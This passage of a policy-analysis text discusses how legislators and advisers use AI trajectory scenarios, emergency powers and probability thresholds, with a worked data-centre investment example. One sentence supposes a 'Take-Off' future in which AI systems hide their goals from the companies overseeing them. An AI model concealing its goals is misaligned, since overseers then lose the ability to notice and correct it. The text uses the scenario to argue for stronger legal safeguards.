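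Parliament needs a wide list of trajectories so that legislators can test each definition in the law against all of them. A law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power may fail in a future like Open Frontier, where freely available models nearly match the best. A law that relies on companies to notice when their systems misbehave may fail in one like Take-Off, where AI systems hide their goals. Covering an extra trajectory often takes only another clause, so parliament should leave one out only if it is extremely unlikely or covering it would do real harm elsewhere. Advisers can still give conditional odds, such as how much less likely a dangerous release would be with the law than without it.

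A review after five years wouldn't be a complete safeguard. If AI automates its own research in 2027, a review in 2032 will come too late. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, very fast AI progress may leave little time to adjust policy as evidence arrives, which is a reason to prepare for several scenarios in advance. Parliament could give a regulator limited emergency powers from the start that a signpost would trigger.

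*A data-centre commitment.* A government is deciding whether to pay for power lines and land for a large data centre that will open in 2030 and take 15 years to repay its cost. If the centre stands empty, the government will lose most of the money. The country is too small to affect the pace of AI, so its advisers can give overall odds, but there is little evidence of how accurate demand forecasts are that far ahead. Losses vary by outcome, but none would be catastrophic.

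Thresholds suit this decision best. Suppose the full project gains 60 units if demand is strong and loses 90 if it is weak, while building half, with the right to extend later, gains 40 or loses 35. Building half is better than building nothing if the chance of strong demand is above about 47%, and building the full project is better than building half if the chance is above about 73%. The adviser only has to say which of these three ranges the chance falls in.

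Odds on AI capability wouldn't answer this, because demand depends on how much people use AI. In Karger and colleagues' survey, experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views about the effects of very capable AI, rather than about how soon it would arrive. The government should therefore ask for odds on electricity use or on contracts with customers. LEAP's experts expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, roughly seven times the level when they were surveyed, and 12% by 2040. Those forecasts suggest strong growth, but not that customers will choose this site.

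If the adviser can only put the chance of strong demand between 65% and 85%, the range includes the 73% threshold. The half-size project is better by about 6 units at 65%, and the full one is better by about 9 at 85%, so neither choice would be a large mistake on average. The government could reasonably build half, because it can still extend the site in 2030 but can't recover the money spent on an empty one.
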